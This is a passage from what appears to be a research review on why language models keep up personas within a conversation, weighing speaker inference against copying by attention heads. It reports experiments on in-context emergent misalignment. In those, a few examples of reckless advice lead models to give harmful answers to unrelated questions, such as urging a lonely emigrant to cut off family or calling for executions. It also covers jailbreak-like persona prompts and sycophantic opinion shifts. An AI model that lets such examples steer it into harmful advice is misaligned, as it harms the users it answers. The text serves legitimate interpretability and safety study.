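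The researchers agreed that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced by examples in the context are "largely role-play". The model works out that the user wants a character and infers from the examples which one. But they argued that the model still takes on a persona this way, because many models go on to show that character's typical behaviour. They thought this might differ from training only in whether the model is aware that it is playing a character. Some, but not all, of the answers in their early tests showed signs of such awareness.

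Unlike the researchers' experiment, the reader's version put all the facts into one user message, which makes it easier to treat them as a description of a third person. But the researchers' concession applies to both versions.

Even if the model is role-playing, copying doesn't explain its behaviour. An actor given only scattered clues about a part has to work out who the character is and recall how such a person behaves, which takes more than repeating the clues. But the model may have inferred that "the user wants me to play Hitler" rather than that "the speaker is Hitler". An accidental persona, like the cynic in the conversation about money, comes with no such request. Fifteen unexplained facts about a stranger also look more like a puzzle for the model to solve than three curt replies about banks.

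If the model is playing a part because the user seems to want it, it should also stop easily. In *Personascope*, a follow-up they describe as work in progress, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of inducing a persona. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully a model adopted the identity, including under pressure to drop it, and how far its values drifted towards harm.

Given 32 biographical examples about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to help when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. It scored 0.48 for identity and only 0.09 for value drift. A system prompt that told it to be Voldemort and answer in character raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.64. When a persona came from examples, the model generally kept the name but dropped the persona when the user asked it to step out of character.

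With only "You are Lord Voldemort" as the system prompt, GPT-4.1 still scored 0.85 for identity, but its value drift fell to 0.18. Much of the harmful behaviour had therefore depended on the instruction to stay in character, and giving the model an identity was not enough to make it act on that character's values.

This counts against a version of speaker inference in which the whole character follows automatically from its name. But the drift score is a hard test, because it mostly measures willingness to help with harm and departures from aligned values, which developers train chat models to resist. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given biographical examples, and it often kept its assistant persona even under a system prompt. This training would suppress a cynical tone or a gloomy opinion less, so either might persist where a willingness to cause harm wouldn't.

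Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to look for signs that the model had adopted the persona's beliefs. The probe is a simple classifier that scores how strongly the model's activations seem to represent a statement as true. For Darwin, they tested false statements that he would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on matching topics that he would have rejected.

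After 32 biographical facts, Llama's probe scores fell for both groups of statements, but by 0.88 less for those the persona would have believed. Since the scores for those statements still fell, the gap doesn't mean that the model had come to treat them as true. Facts taken at random from the other personas produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral facts about the world produced a gap of 0.33, so most of the effect in Llama didn't depend on the facts being about the right person. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

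The small shift is consistent with role-play and doesn't count against speaker inference. To predict what Aristotle would say about the Sun, a model needs to represent his belief but doesn't need to share it. The random biographies also came from other historical personas, so they were still evidence of a speaker from the past.

### Predicting real individuals

A model that plays Darwin convincingly might be relying on existing writing about Darwin. Testing whether a description also helps a model predict an ordinary person requires records of that person's behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses Psych-201, a collection of such records for 208,021 participants in psychology experiments.

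One experiment placed an interview before the transcript of each participant's session, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. It then tested whether the interview made the model assign a higher probability to the person's actual responses. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small, so the interview made practically no difference. This held for both base and instruction-tuned models, and also in developmental studies, where age is known to affect how people respond.

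The measure could detect improvement from other sources. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the collection, predicted responses in new tasks better than the original model did (d = 0.28).

This is evidence against the idea that a model can accurately predict an individual from a few facts about them. It is much weaker evidence against speaker inference in persona experiments. The transcripts covered whole sessions, so the model usually had the participant's earlier responses, which are probably better evidence about the next response than age or education. People of the same age and education also differ a great deal, so a description could lead a model to infer the right sort of person and still barely help it predict one person's responses.

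A persona can also persist without being accurate. A model could give the cynic a bitter remark about friendship because it learned from fiction that cynics talk that way, even if most real people who distrust banks are kind to their friends. Binz and colleagues' finding is a reason to expect inferred speakers to be stock characters.

### Which forms of copying these experiments exclude

The biographical experiments rule out both literal copying and copying from a similar earlier question as the source of the new answers. None of the facts answered a question about gender roles or world rule, so a head had no answer to reuse. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments did not rule out copying from a similar question.

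Ordinary concept copying also fails to explain this behaviour. A head that copies the meaning of a sentence about favourite music can supply other words about music, but not a view of dictatorship. It could supply that view only if earlier parts of the model had already combined the facts into a representation of Hitler. A later head might then copy that representation, which would be the result of an inference about who the facts describe.

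It's harder to rule out that the model associates the facts with other traits without inferring anything about the speaker. The tags show that the facts don't affect every answer equally. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues also found no case where a model's values drifted strongly while it hardly adopted the identity, although loose associations might be expected to produce some. Neither result is decisive, because an attention head could use the tags to select associations, and a stronger prompt could increase both value drift and identity adoption for separate reasons. A more direct test would give the model the same biography but attribute it to someone other than the speaker.

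Teaspoons have no connection with medical advice, so the nonsense questions should rule out even association by subject. That conclusion is provisional for now, because an excess of Yes answers could have favoured one kind of advice.

None of these experiments rules out copying as a cause of persistence in ordinary conversations. They removed the material for copying to test for other causes. When a cynic's catchphrases are still in the transcript, a model can both copy them and infer that the speaker is a cynic.

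## Experiments that keep the words and change who said them

Attributing the same words to another speaker should greatly weaken a persona if the model infers who is talking, but should have little effect if the model copies earlier text. However, changing the speaker also changes the tokens around the words, and often what the user seems to want.

### The same eight answers as examples and as documents

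The most thorough experiment of this kind concerns in-context emergent misalignment, in which a few narrow examples of harmful answers in a prompt lead a model to answer unrelated questions harmfully. Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in any of several fields, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. The usual prompts for producing emergent misalignment in context both expose the model to harmful text and set up a pattern for it to continue, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* separates these two factors.

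The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two versions. The first version presented each piece as the assistant's answer to a user's question, under headings for prompt and response, and ended with a new question and an empty response for the model to fill in. The second presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts from documents to consult, without the users' questions.

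They drew ten separate sets of eight for each subject and followed each set with 64 test questions, which gave 640 answers per subject in each form. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical danger, so they also analysed a strict subset of 35 questions that did not involve money, danger, health, crime or people in acute distress.

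| Advice | Questions | Misaligned after examples (%) | Misaligned after documents (%) | Gap (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | all 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 |
| Money | strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Sports | all 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Sports | strict 35 | 31.4 | 1.4 | 30.0 |

The gap appeared in all ten sets for both subjects, though its size ranged from 11 to 44 points. If the form made no difference, the chance of all ten gaps going in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024. The gap also appeared on most of the 35 strict questions, 21 for money and 22 for sports, so a few odd questions didn't produce it.

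One question in a later test was from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, but after the documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

Two people also labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which form had produced them, and a third settled the six cases where they disagreed. They judged 31.3 per cent of the answers after the money examples to be misaligned, and none of those after the documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3 and 1.3 per cent. The judge model's rates for the same answers were within four percentage points. In a smaller audit of the study's further experiments, a human rater confirmed all 14 answers that the judge had marked as misaligned and found 20 that it had missed. All 20 came from prompts that asked the model to continue in the style of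 the text, so the rates below for such prompts are probably too low.

The document results show that harmful words in the prompt aren't enough on their own to make a model's answers harmful. The researchers scored whole answers and didn't measure the probabilities of single tokens, so contextual entrainment may still have made words from the advice more probable in both forms. If it did, that effect alone wasn't enough to make the answers harmful.

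### Whether a matching slot explains the gap

Induction heads could produce a gap without any estimate of the speaker. In the example form, the same heading comes right before each harmful answer and right before the point where the model starts to write. A head that attended to the text after earlier copies of that heading would reach eight harmful answers in the example form and none in the documents. Strict copying of those answers couldn't produce advice about loneliness, but a head that copied more loosely, carrying forward something like recklessness, might.

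The researchers presented the same money advice in eight formats to see which features mattered, and collected 128 answers for each. In two of the formats, they added a request to continue in the manner of the text.

| How the advice appeared | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as examples | 37.5 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
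| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without their heading | 0.0 |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9 |
| The same log, with the request | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the request | 68.0 |

When a label was used to disown the answers, the effect almost disappeared, even though the question-and-answer format was still there to match. The documents had no such format, but they became the most harmful version once the user asked the model to continue in their manner. A repeated format is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the spread.

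Induction heads may still contribute. The labelled versions would be a weaker test if their final slot didn't resemble the earlier ones. A head could also find the harmful answers but have its output suppressed because of the label. In that case, some other part of the model must have interpreted the label, and the explanation would depend on that part.

### Why an assistant's own history had so little effect

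Speaker inference predicts both the main gap and the effect of the labels. Someone who gives reckless advice is probably reckless, while someone who quotes it as a bad example probably isn't.

The log of an assistant's responses is harder to explain. It attributes the advice to an assistant and doesn't disown it, yet the model gave misaligned answers only 3.9 per cent of the time with the log in its prompt. When the researchers described a reckless persona outright and gave no examples, the model's answers to the same 64 questions were misaligned 68.8 per cent of the time. If that is the reckless speaker's own rate and the default assistant's is zero, the formula from the example of the cynic gives the reckless speaker a posterior of 0.55 with the examples and 0.06 with the log. The odds differ by a factor of about 20, although both prompts contain the same eight answers.

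A further experiment put the advice into real earlier turns of the conversation, each one a reply by the assistant to a user's question. This makes it harder to argue that the model took the log for a record of some other assistant. For comparison, the researchers delivered the same advice as the output of a tool, a program that the assistant calls for information. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 with 35 new questions and three sets of advice, which gave 105 answers per condition.

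| Model and advice | Assistant's turns (%) | Assistant's turns, with request (%) | Tool output (%) | Tool output, with request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, money | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, money | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Without the request, the assistant's own turns had hardly any effect. When the advice came as examples typed into a single message, Gemini gave misaligned answers to the same questions 53 to 68 per cent of the time. Neither explanation easily accounts for this difference, because real turns repeat the marker that opens each assistant reply, which induction heads can use as a cue for copying, and are also the most direct evidence about the speaker who has to answer next.

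A defender of speaker inference could reply that the prior differs between the two formats. Post-training uses the chat format, so the default assistant has a very high prior probability there, and eight bad answers may not overcome it. Examples typed under plain headings look more like a document from another source, whose respondent could be anyone. This seems plausible to me, but nobody predicted it beforehand.

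 It also leaves the size of the difference unexplained.

The model may also fail to accept the inserted turns as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that some recent models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote an earlier assistant turn, and often drift back to their usual answers even when they don't report noticing (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). If Gemini recognized that the inserted turns weren't its own, they were poor evidence about the speaker, and replies that a model had really written might have had more effect.

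When the researchers varied the number of money examples, misaligned answers made up about 40 per cent of the coherent ones after two, four or eight examples, 27 per cent after 16 and 8 per cent after 64. Neither explanation predicts this fall, because extra examples should give the model more evidence for the same speaker and more text to copy. Refusals rose as the context grew, so the model's safety training may have overridden the examples' influence. But the researchers used only one set of examples in this test, so the later examples may have differed in kind from the earlier ones.

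Grok provides the best evidence that the source matters. Given the same advice about money and the same request, it gave misaligned answers to 35.2 per cent of questions when the advice appeared in assistant turns and 1.0 per cent when it appeared in tool output. Asked how society should treat criminals, it called for immediate executions after the assistant turns, but after the tool output it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation. The request's effect was 34.3 percentage points larger with assistant turns than with tool output for money and 17.1 points larger for sports, while in Gemini the difference was close to zero. Both Grok differences have confidence intervals above zero, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests.

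Speaker inference explains Grok's behaviour, because a tool's output is not evidence about the assistant that called it. Training a model to treat tool output as information and never as a guide to conduct would also explain it. A third possibility is that the request refers to the assistant's earlier responses, and a conversation in which a tool supplied the advice may contain none.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, because they gave no misaligned answers after either examples or documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap for false beliefs but practically none for money. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with up to 128 examples, since most of them refused or became incoherent. These results limit how common the effect can be, but they don't help choose between the explanations, because a model that never gives a harmful answer has no gap to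 explain. The first three models were also tested on only 32 answers per condition, so a model that gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing none.

### Following a request to continue

Ordinary instruction following is a simpler explanation for much of this. Chat models do what users ask, and a user who asks for more in the manner of a harmful text is asking for harm. This explains why the request made even documents produce misaligned answers, and why it had no such effect with safe text. With safe documents of matching length, the request produced no misaligned answers on the strict questions, compared with 54.3 per cent for the harmful ones in both subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* acknowledges that instruction following predicts this pattern.

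The request also had about as much effect as telling the model whom to play. With money as the topic, the model gave misaligned answers 66 per cent of the time after harmful documents with the request, compared with 69 per cent after a direct description of a persona. The figures were 54 and 42 per cent for sports, and 33 per cent in both cases for false beliefs.

In one test, the researchers kept the user's message identical and added a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. The rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to zero out of 105 in all four combinations of subject and request. The system message changed the status of the text, as an experiment on attribution should, but it also had more authority than the user's message, so the result supports instruction following at least as well as speaker inference.

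The original examples are harder to explain as instruction following because they came with no request. The explanation works only if an unfinished pattern counts as an implied request. A reader of the Hitler experiments suspected something similar, that the model had recognised an invitation to play a role. The disowning labels would then work by withdrawing the implied request.

Even so, an instruction to continue doesn't contain the answer. A model that has seen eight pieces of advice about money and must now advise a lonely emigrant in the same manner has to work out what the eight have in common and apply it to a different subject. It might do this by representing a reckless adviser, or only a rule such as "recommend the most extreme option". The experiments can't distinguish these, because both lead to the same answers.

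An attempt to find the mechanism inside a model was inconclusive. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, a direction in the activations distinguished harmful text accompanied by the request from the other combinations, including on questions and subjects that weren't used to find it. Steering along this direction did not reliably produce or remove misaligned answers, and did no better than steering along control directions.

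The conditions with real assistant turns and no request are the most relevant to a persona that persists by accident. In those conditions, the harm spread to at most 4.8 per cent of answers, though a trait that safety training doesn't target might have spread further.

### The same text credited to the model, the user or a third party

Other researchers have relabelled text that isn't harmful. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr et al. (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt seemed to let the model choose which essay to write. They compared this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to adjust their attitudes to fit what they have freely done.

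Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the experiment but had the user supply the essay in some conversations and the model write it in others. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted toward the essay's position in both cases, and also when the exchange was presented as a single block of text with tags showing who wrote each part. They conclude that authorship makes no difference and that the model is merely sensitive to its context.

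This is the clearest evidence against speaker inference among the relabelling studies, because the model had to produce the opinion afresh. But an effect under both labels doesn't prove that the effects are equally large, and a user's essay can also sway an opinion because chat models tend to agree with their users. The opinion was also about the same man as the essay, so copying the essay's meaning would be enough to explain it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say that new data invalidate the finding, and the dispute remains open.

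*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories in which pairs of characters react to the same kind of event in opposing ways. After training, the assistant behaved like whichever character more closely resembled an assistant, even when the event came in the first message and there were no earlier turns to match. Models without post-training showed the same preference when a few examples in the context set up the persona. The stories contained both behaviours, so their presence alone doesn't explain the preference. A model that learns about kinds of speaker, however, should learn most about itself from the character it resembles. Because the models learned these behaviours through changes to their weights, the result is only a parallel to persistence within a conversation.

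Two more studies changed the speaker label cleanly but measured only whether the model kept a planted answer, not whether any wider trait followed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When they told the model that the first choice came from another language model, the rates were nearly equal, at 33.2 per cent with the choice visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden.

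Copying the visible answer should have worked equally well under either label. Kumaran and colleagues also used a task the model never got wrong, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time and its own correct answer 8.8 per cent of the time, so it wasn't repeating whatever appeared in its earlier turn.

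Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, showed models a position on a moral dilemma that the models hadn't preferred, and said it was the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o adopted the position 91 per cent of the time when told it was its own, 44 per cent when told it was the user's and 17 per cent when told it was another AI's. Much of this effect depended on the word "your". The gap between the model itself and another AI was smaller in newer models, at 5 to 27 percentage points, perhaps because they are less ready to believe a false report of what they said.

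After an argument for its original view, GPT-4o still favoured the planted position in about a quarter of cases, and the proportion was practically the same whoever the position had been attributed to. Attribution therefore affected whether GPT-4o adopted the position but not whether it kept it, so different mechanisms may explain why a model adopts a persona and why the persona persists.

There is also some evidence that models internally track who said something and use that information. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares claims credited to an outside source with identical claims credited to the user. The researchers averaged the activations for each attribution over 800 items, then shifted the activations for one towards the other without altering the claim. When they shifted the activations for a source's claim towards those for a user's claim, the difference in how often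 three open-weight models accepted the two kinds of claim shrank by 55 to 60 per cent. Speaker inference needs a signal of this kind, but here the signal affected only whether a model accepted a claim, and neither label attributed the claim to the model itself.

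## Experiments that disable attention heads

Besides changing labels in the text, researchers can keep the text the same and disable some of the attention heads that process it. If a persona depends on copying heads, disabling those heads should make it fade.

### How to tell what a head contributes

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero, but this can do damage unrelated to the head's function. Suppose one number in the output normally lies between 4 and 6. Later layers were trained on numbers in that range, so a zero may disrupt them even on tasks where the head contributes no information. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, in this case about 5. Later layers then receive a typical number that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so the model loses whatever information the head had gathered from that prompt.

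Disabling any 20 heads might make a model perform worse, so researchers repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. The comparison is fairest when these heads come from the same layers as the original ones, since damage to an early layer can affect every layer after it.

Comparing against randomly chosen heads can't show which kind of head matters when two kinds overlap. Function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, often score fairly high as induction heads too. Suppose a model has 20 heads of each kind, with six heads in both groups, and only the function vector heads matter for some task, each adding three percentage points to accuracy. Disabling all 20 induction heads then lowers accuracy by 18 points, far more than disabling 20 random heads would. The induction heads seem to matter, but disabling only the 14 that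 aren't also function vector heads wouldn't change accuracy. Researchers therefore have to separate the two groups before attributing the effect to either.

Separating the two sets of heads can also hide a contribution. If the six shared heads helped because they copy, leaving them on would make copying look useless. And if either set can do a job alone, disabling one may change nothing, even though both normally contribute.

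### Induction heads and function vector heads

A model given the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by "early", will usually answer "late". The outputs of some heads on such a prompt encode the task of giving the opposite. If researchers add those outputs to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often gives opposites too.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score based on its prefix matching, averaged over 1,000 random sequences.

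The function vector score takes three steps. The researchers first averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they put the average output into the model while it processed a shuffled prompt. For each head,

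function vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, average output inserted) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

averaged over tasks and prompts. If inserting the output raised the probability of "late" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt.

The induction heads and function vector heads were the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, which is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

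The researchers then used mean ablation to disable between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads. Disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, which agrees with earlier studies. Disabling the top function vector heads reduced it even more.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two results widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

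The comparison slightly favors heads chosen by the function vector score. That score measures how much a head improves answers to few-shot tasks (tasks shown by a few examples), so disabling the heads it selects should harm those answers most. The induction score measures only where a head attends. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The finding about induction heads doesn't depend on the advantage, though, because disabling them did no more harm than disabling randomly chosen heads.

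Yin and Steinhardt also argue against the idea that function vector heads work by combining induction with something else, because function vector heads with lower induction scores still mattered. However, "lower" means outside the top 2 per cent, so many of these heads could still rank high. Since most heads hardly do any induction, even a high-ranking head may not copy much, but the experiment doesn't rule out some copying.

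### Why the result differs from the one in 2022

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt computed the same score on 10,000 passages after removing either induction heads or function vector heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more, though the difference shrank in larger models.

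So the same heads can matter a great deal for predicting ordinary text and very little for the few-shot tests. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and a model that copies them predicts later tokens better. In the few-shot tests, the correct answer didn't appear in the prompt, so the model couldn't get it by copying a token.

A persona's behaviour divides in a similar way. In the invented conversation about savings accounts and credit cards, repeating "Sure" resembles what the loss score measures, because the word is already in the text. The sour remark about visiting a sick friend in March resembles a few-shot answer, because the model must produce something new that fits a pattern. If personas work like these tasks, disabling pure induction heads in a large model would remove some of the catchphrases and leave the attitude almost intact. This is a guess, because a cynical outlook has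 no definite rule, unlike a task such as giving opposites.

Function vector heads could also maintain a persona without any representation of a speaker. A head might encode the task as "answer briefly and assume the worst of people", just as it encodes "give the opposite". This would be enough to produce the remark about March, but not to connect archaic bird names with a count of 38 states, because no rule for naming birds gives a number of states.

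The way heads develop during training makes it harder to treat copying and task learning as wholly separate. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on that later declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Disabling heads in a finished model can't test this, because it doesn't show which heads the model needed during training.

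### Copying a word or its meaning

Removing token-copying heads is a poor test of copying in general if other heads copy meanings. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of head by using the way models split words into tokens. "Waxwing", for example, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing".

They built prompts in which a run of random tokens led up to "waxwing", then repeated the run and stopped just before the second "waxwing". They also made a version with different tokens in the first half, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact prompt into the altered one, at the point just before "w", and checked whether "ax" became more probable as the token after "w". A head that copies one token at a time would mainly make "w" more probable. If a head also makes "ax" more probable, it is probably carrying the whole word, which marks it as a concept induction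 head. For token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of words and measured the probability of the next token.

The attention patterns are consistent with this interpretation. Token heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy, and concept heads mostly attended to the end of the next word, where other research has found that models tend to store the word's meaning.

To test what each kind of head does, the researchers gave four models a list of ten words and had them complete a second list. Depending on the test, the second list repeated the first, translated it, or gave synonyms or opposites. In another test, both lists were the same random tokens. The researchers mean-ablated one kind of head at a time. The results for Llama-2-7B are below.

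| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate into English | Little change | Large drop |
| Give synonyms or opposites | Little change | Large drop |

Each kind of head acts as a control for the other. Disabling concept heads didn't hurt the copying of random tokens, as it should have if it had simply damaged the model. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

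The model could still copy English words after each ablation because either kind of head can copy them. Ablation can therefore miss the contribution of one kind of head when the other can do the same job. Like English words, a cynic's opinions about banks have both wording and meaning, so the model might still repeat them without its token heads, even if those heads normally help.

Llama-3-8B also paraphrased computer code after the researchers disabled 32 of its token heads. Asked to copy a short Python loop that picks out every second item in a list, it wrote a one-line expression intended to do the same thing. A persona could survive the loss of these heads because the model still copies meanings. But these experiments tested only single words, names and short passages, and nobody has shown that the heads that copy their meanings also carry an attitude from one subject to another.

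Feucht and colleagues also separated a word's meaning from the task of translating it. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. For instance, when the model was given a German-to-Russian prompt with outputs from a French-to-English prompt, it translated the German word into English.

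Concept heads and function vector heads partly overlap, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models was also the strongest function vector head. If disabling concept heads made a persona vanish, researchers would have to account for this overlap before concluding that the persona depended on copying meanings.

### The heads behind contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads behind contextual entrainment by attaching a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to make the correct answer score higher than the distracting word from the context while turning off as few heads as possible.

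For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads. When asked for the capital of Nigeria after being told that the capital of Germany is Moscow, the intact model still ranked Abuja first, but it ranked Berlin second and Moscow fourth. Setting the 36 heads to zero moved Berlin to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. The average rank of the distracting word over all the test questions on capitals was 1,757 without the distracting sentence, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the sentence present and the heads off. With the heads off, the model could still learn from examples, and its accuracy at correcting spelling and translating fell by no more than about three percentage points.

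Niu and colleagues found different heads for different relations, such as capitals and currencies, and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Liu and Chu looked for heads that different relations share. They repeated the search at the level of whole sentences for 16 relations in six models, then kept the heads that at least eight of the searches had turned off. These made up 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. Entrainment is again the gain in log-probability per token.

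| Heads disabled | Entrainment | Accuracy without the sentence (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Heads found for that relation | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

A gain of 2.02 means that the sentence makes a typical token about 7.5 times more probable. Turning off the shared heads reduces this factor to about three, and turning off the same number of random heads leaves it unchanged. Turning off the heads found for a single relation removes nearly all the effect but lowers accuracy more on questions asked without any distraction.

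Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, explain how both findings could be right. They put a true but irrelevant sentence before a question, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" before a question about China's capital. This reduces the lead in raw score that "Beijing" has over "Tokyo". They define recovery as the share of the lost lead that disabling some heads restores. If the lead falls from 5 to 3 and disabling heads raises it to 4, recovery is 0.5.

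Researchers searched for heads on 19 kinds of relation in Llama-3.1-8B and disabled the top 80 each time. Disabling heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, somewhat less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. But heads found on a mixture of relations did at least as well overall, with an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for heads found on the matching relation. Disabling heads that the separate searches rarely found gave a recovery of only 0.08. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a shared set of heads, with smaller contributions that depend on the subject.

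A recovery above 1 means that the lead ended up larger than it was before the distracting sentence. Disabling the heads did more than cancel that sentence's effect, so the heads probably have other functions too, or the ablation disturbed something else.

The most useful result for understanding personas is that a model can lose much of its tendency to repeat words and still learn tasks from examples. Repetition and learning from examples therefore can't depend on entirely the same heads. Disabling the shared heads might make a cynical persona use its favourite words less but leave it cynical. Liu and Chu's survey experiments would have suited a similar test, because a stance on one subject shifted answers on another. But Liu and Chu used only factual statements to search for heads and measure their effect.

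### Carrying over a change to an answer

Some heads have the structure of an induction circuit but carry something more general than a word or its meaning. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. All six models tested learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and more often with more examples. In these tests the answer to the final sum never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

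Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-9B produces the extra one in sums such as 1+1=3. They propose that the model has computed the normal sum, 2, by the first equals sign. At the next token, 3, a previous-token head attends to the equals sign and registers the mismatch. At the final equals sign, other heads attend to the earlier answers, as induction heads would, but retrieve the mismatch instead of the answer itself. The researchers call these function induction heads.

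To test the idea, the researchers replaced the outputs of six such heads with their outputs from a prompt containing ordinary sums. With 16 examples, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86 per cent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Outputs from ordinary sums may also push the model towards ordinary addition, so this is weaker evidence than mean ablation would give that the model needs the six heads. A second test didn't rely on disrupting the model. Given "2=2" and then "3=", a model should write 3, but adding the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones shifted it towards 4.

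The rule for adding one was split across several heads. One made the next number more likely, another made the original number less likely, and a third made all larger digits more likely.

Function induction heads are different from the function vector heads identified in earlier research. In Llama 2, the function vector heads are before the 20th layer, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that both do the same general job, but that the later heads are used when a task has several steps and the last step happens late in the model.

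Something similar could sustain a persona. A model reading the question about the savings account might internally form a helpful answer, then read a sneering reply instead. If attention heads carried this mismatch forward, they could make the model's normally sympathetic answer about the sick friend shorter and more contemptuous. The model would then behave in a new way on a new subject without having worked out who was speaking.

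This possibility is hard to distinguish from speaker inference. Both imply that a reply the default assistant would have given anyway has little effect, because function induction finds no mismatch and speaker inference gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. They differ over behaviours that are linked only because the same type of person shows them. Speaker inference could produce these, but a shift towards contempt wouldn't. So far the evidence for function induction comes from tasks with exact rules, which are much better defined than a tone of voice. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in tasks such as shifting letters along the alphabet, choosing the option after the correct one and adding in base 8.

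### Heads that carry a user's opinion

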